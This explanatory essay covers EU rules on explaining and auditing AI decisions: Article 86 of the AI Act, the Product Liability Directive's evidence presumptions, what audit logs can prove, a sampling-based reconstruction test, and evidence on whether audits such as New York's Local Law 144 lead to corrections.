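For most AI systems listed in Annex III, Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask the deployer to explain a decision based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

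For the applicant with the career break, a truthful explanation might read: "The tool gave you 66 points and ranked you 161st of 640. The recruiter shortlisted 128 people, the lowest with 71 points, and did not open your CV." The employer can write this only because the log includes the recruiter's actions. The employer should also disclose that tests found an average penalty of eight points for career breaks. The tool's stated reason, "limited recent experience", would be misleading on its own.

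Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of solely automated decisions, and in *SCHUFA* (2023) the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if others draw strongly on it. The recruiter who rejected this applicant relied on the ranking alone, so the GDPR probably applies. Article 86 matters more for an applicant whose CV a recruiter read and weighed against the score. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right takes precedence. That may understate its use in hiring, where a person usually takes part in the decision. A more serious weakness is that Article 86 entitles applicants to an explanation but not to a new decision.

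### Records in a product liability case

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026; a May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December. Older software stays under the old rules unless a later update substantially modifies it.

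Suppose a hospital buys a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The system gives no warning about one patient, who suffers lasting injury and sues the manufacturer. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read them. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form people can understand, so raw logs may not be enough. According to a recital, the manufacturer may have to compile new documents for this purpose.

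The consequences depend on why a record is missing.

| Situation | Probable consequence |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has the logs and fails to disclose them | The court presumes a defect |
| The system cannot create logs that the law requires | The court presumes a defect |
| The manufacturer lawfully deleted the logs before the dispute | No automatic presumption, since the duty covers only evidence at its disposal |
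| Only the hospital has the logs | National law decides whether the hospital must produce them |

The second row is based on recital 46 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853*, and recital 43 leaves evidence from third parties to national law. In the third case, the patient can still argue that the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then only has to show that a defect was likely and, under recital 48, does not have to explain how the AI system works.

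Presuming a defect does not establish that it caused the injury, but the court must also presume causation if the injury is typical of such a defect. The manufacturer can rebut every presumption, and good logs may be its best evidence. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the responsible company, normally up to a limit of ten years. A manufacturer that deletes all its logs after six months may therefore lose evidence that would have cleared it.

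The directive will rarely help a rejected job applicant, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data, but not a lost job. Without such harm, the applicant has to rely on equal-treatment law, under which the employer must disprove discrimination once the facts suggest it. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a refusal to disclose any information could count against the employer.

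Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve states had drafts, seven (including France) had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, lists the same three states but counts only eight published bills. Until a state adopts its law, an injured person there cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. The laws may also differ in ways that matter for logs. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe "excessive difficulties" in less demanding terms, which could make a presumption easier to obtain.

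### What a record can prove

An audit trail can support the claim that an event happened, that people followed a procedure or that the system met its requirements. Lawyers and auditors should assess these claims separately, because each needs different evidence.

| Claim about the CV-ranking tool | What the record contributes | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Event: the tool gave application A-20418 a score of 66 | The log entry, with its timestamp and protection against tampering | An independent trace, such as the rejection letter |
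| Procedure: a recruiter reviewed the ranking before rejecting anyone | When the recruiter opened the list and which CVs they opened | The written procedure, interviews and tests with planted errors |
| Requirement: the tool misjudges at most 3.5% of applications from women | The version in use and the scores it gave | Correct answers to compare the scores with |

The claim about requirements matters most to an authority, but the log provides the least evidence for it. The employer's log gains 40,000 scores a year but contains no correct answers to check them against. To test the claim, the authority needs the recruiters' blind re-assessments. It also has to check that the recruiters agree with one another, since the error rate means little if they do not.

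Accuracy is only one of the requirements. The authority has to examine the training data to judge whether they were suitable, which Article 74 allows. It has to watch recruiters use the tool to judge whether people can oversee it. In each case, the log helps the authority to choose what to test and to link the result to the version the company sold.

### A reconstruction test

An auditor can test whether the records are good enough to reconstruct a decision. The Act does not prescribe how, but a test for the CV-ranking tool could work as follows.

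1. The auditor defines success in advance. The records must yield the input, the versions, the score and rank, the recruiter's actions and the letter sent to the applicant.
2. The auditor draws 30 past decisions at random from the employer's personnel system. A sample from the tool's own log could never include a decision that the tool failed to log. About 24 of the 30 will be rejections.
3. Someone who had no part in the decisions rebuilds each one from the archive, without help from the recruiters involved.
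4. The company runs each CV through the archived model again. The score must match the old one within the variation that repeated runs normally show.
5. The auditor compares the result with outside traces, such as the mail server's copy of the letter.
6. Any missing or contradictory element counts as a failure, and the auditor notes the cause.

Thirty successes look impressive but prove less than they seem to, because a small sample can easily miss a rare failure.

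| True share of decisions that nobody can rebuild | Chance that all 30 succeed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

After 30 successes, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%, which could still mean failures in almost 4,000 applications a year. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 decisions without a failure. At 20 minutes each, that would take 100 hours instead of ten.

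A small sample can reveal bad records more easily than it can confirm good ones. If two of the 30 decisions fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, but the causes may be more useful than the rate. If both failures date from the week the employer moved its servers, the auditor should check every decision from that week. The auditor should also rebuild some deliberately chosen cases, such as complaints and decisions made on the day of an update, and report them separately so they don't distort the estimate.

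The test checks the records but not the quality of the decisions. Application A-20418 would pass easily because model 1.0.3 would give it the same unfair score again.

### Do audits lead to corrections?

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect. The closest precedent is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

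These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or is not covered by it. The AI Act reduces this problem for providers by requiring those that rely on the exception in Article 6(3) to register the system in an EU database.

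Enforcement in New York was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Groves and colleagues (2024) conducted 16 interviews for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors had trouble getting data.

Elsewhere, companies have improved their products after an audit. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of three companies' face-analysis products, which were worst for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested new versions released within months and found that error rates for this group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies outside the first audit had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. The three companies might have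 improved without the audit, since this was not a controlled experiment. But the researchers measured results and named the companies, whereas the New York law relied mostly on employers to publish documents about themselves.

Critics of mandatory records can therefore argue that companies will produce files for inspectors without changing their systems. Liability may make this worse, because an engineer who writes "the model seems to penalise career breaks" creates a document that a claimant could later obtain. Reed Smith warns that in many member states legal privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. The presumption of a defect applies when a company withholds a document, but not when it never wrote one. Some companies may conclude that it is safer to discuss such problems by phone.

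Records still matter because a company cannot correct a fault it cannot trace. Anthropic's stored transcripts let it find its three incidents quickly, although it looked only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. The AI Act also gives authorities access to training data, individual logs and the system itself, which New York's law did not, but they have to use that access. An inspector could ask the CV company for every fault its monitoring found in the past year and what it changed as a result, and then test whether each fault is gone. If the company has no faults to list after 40,000 applications, the inspector should examine the monitoring first.
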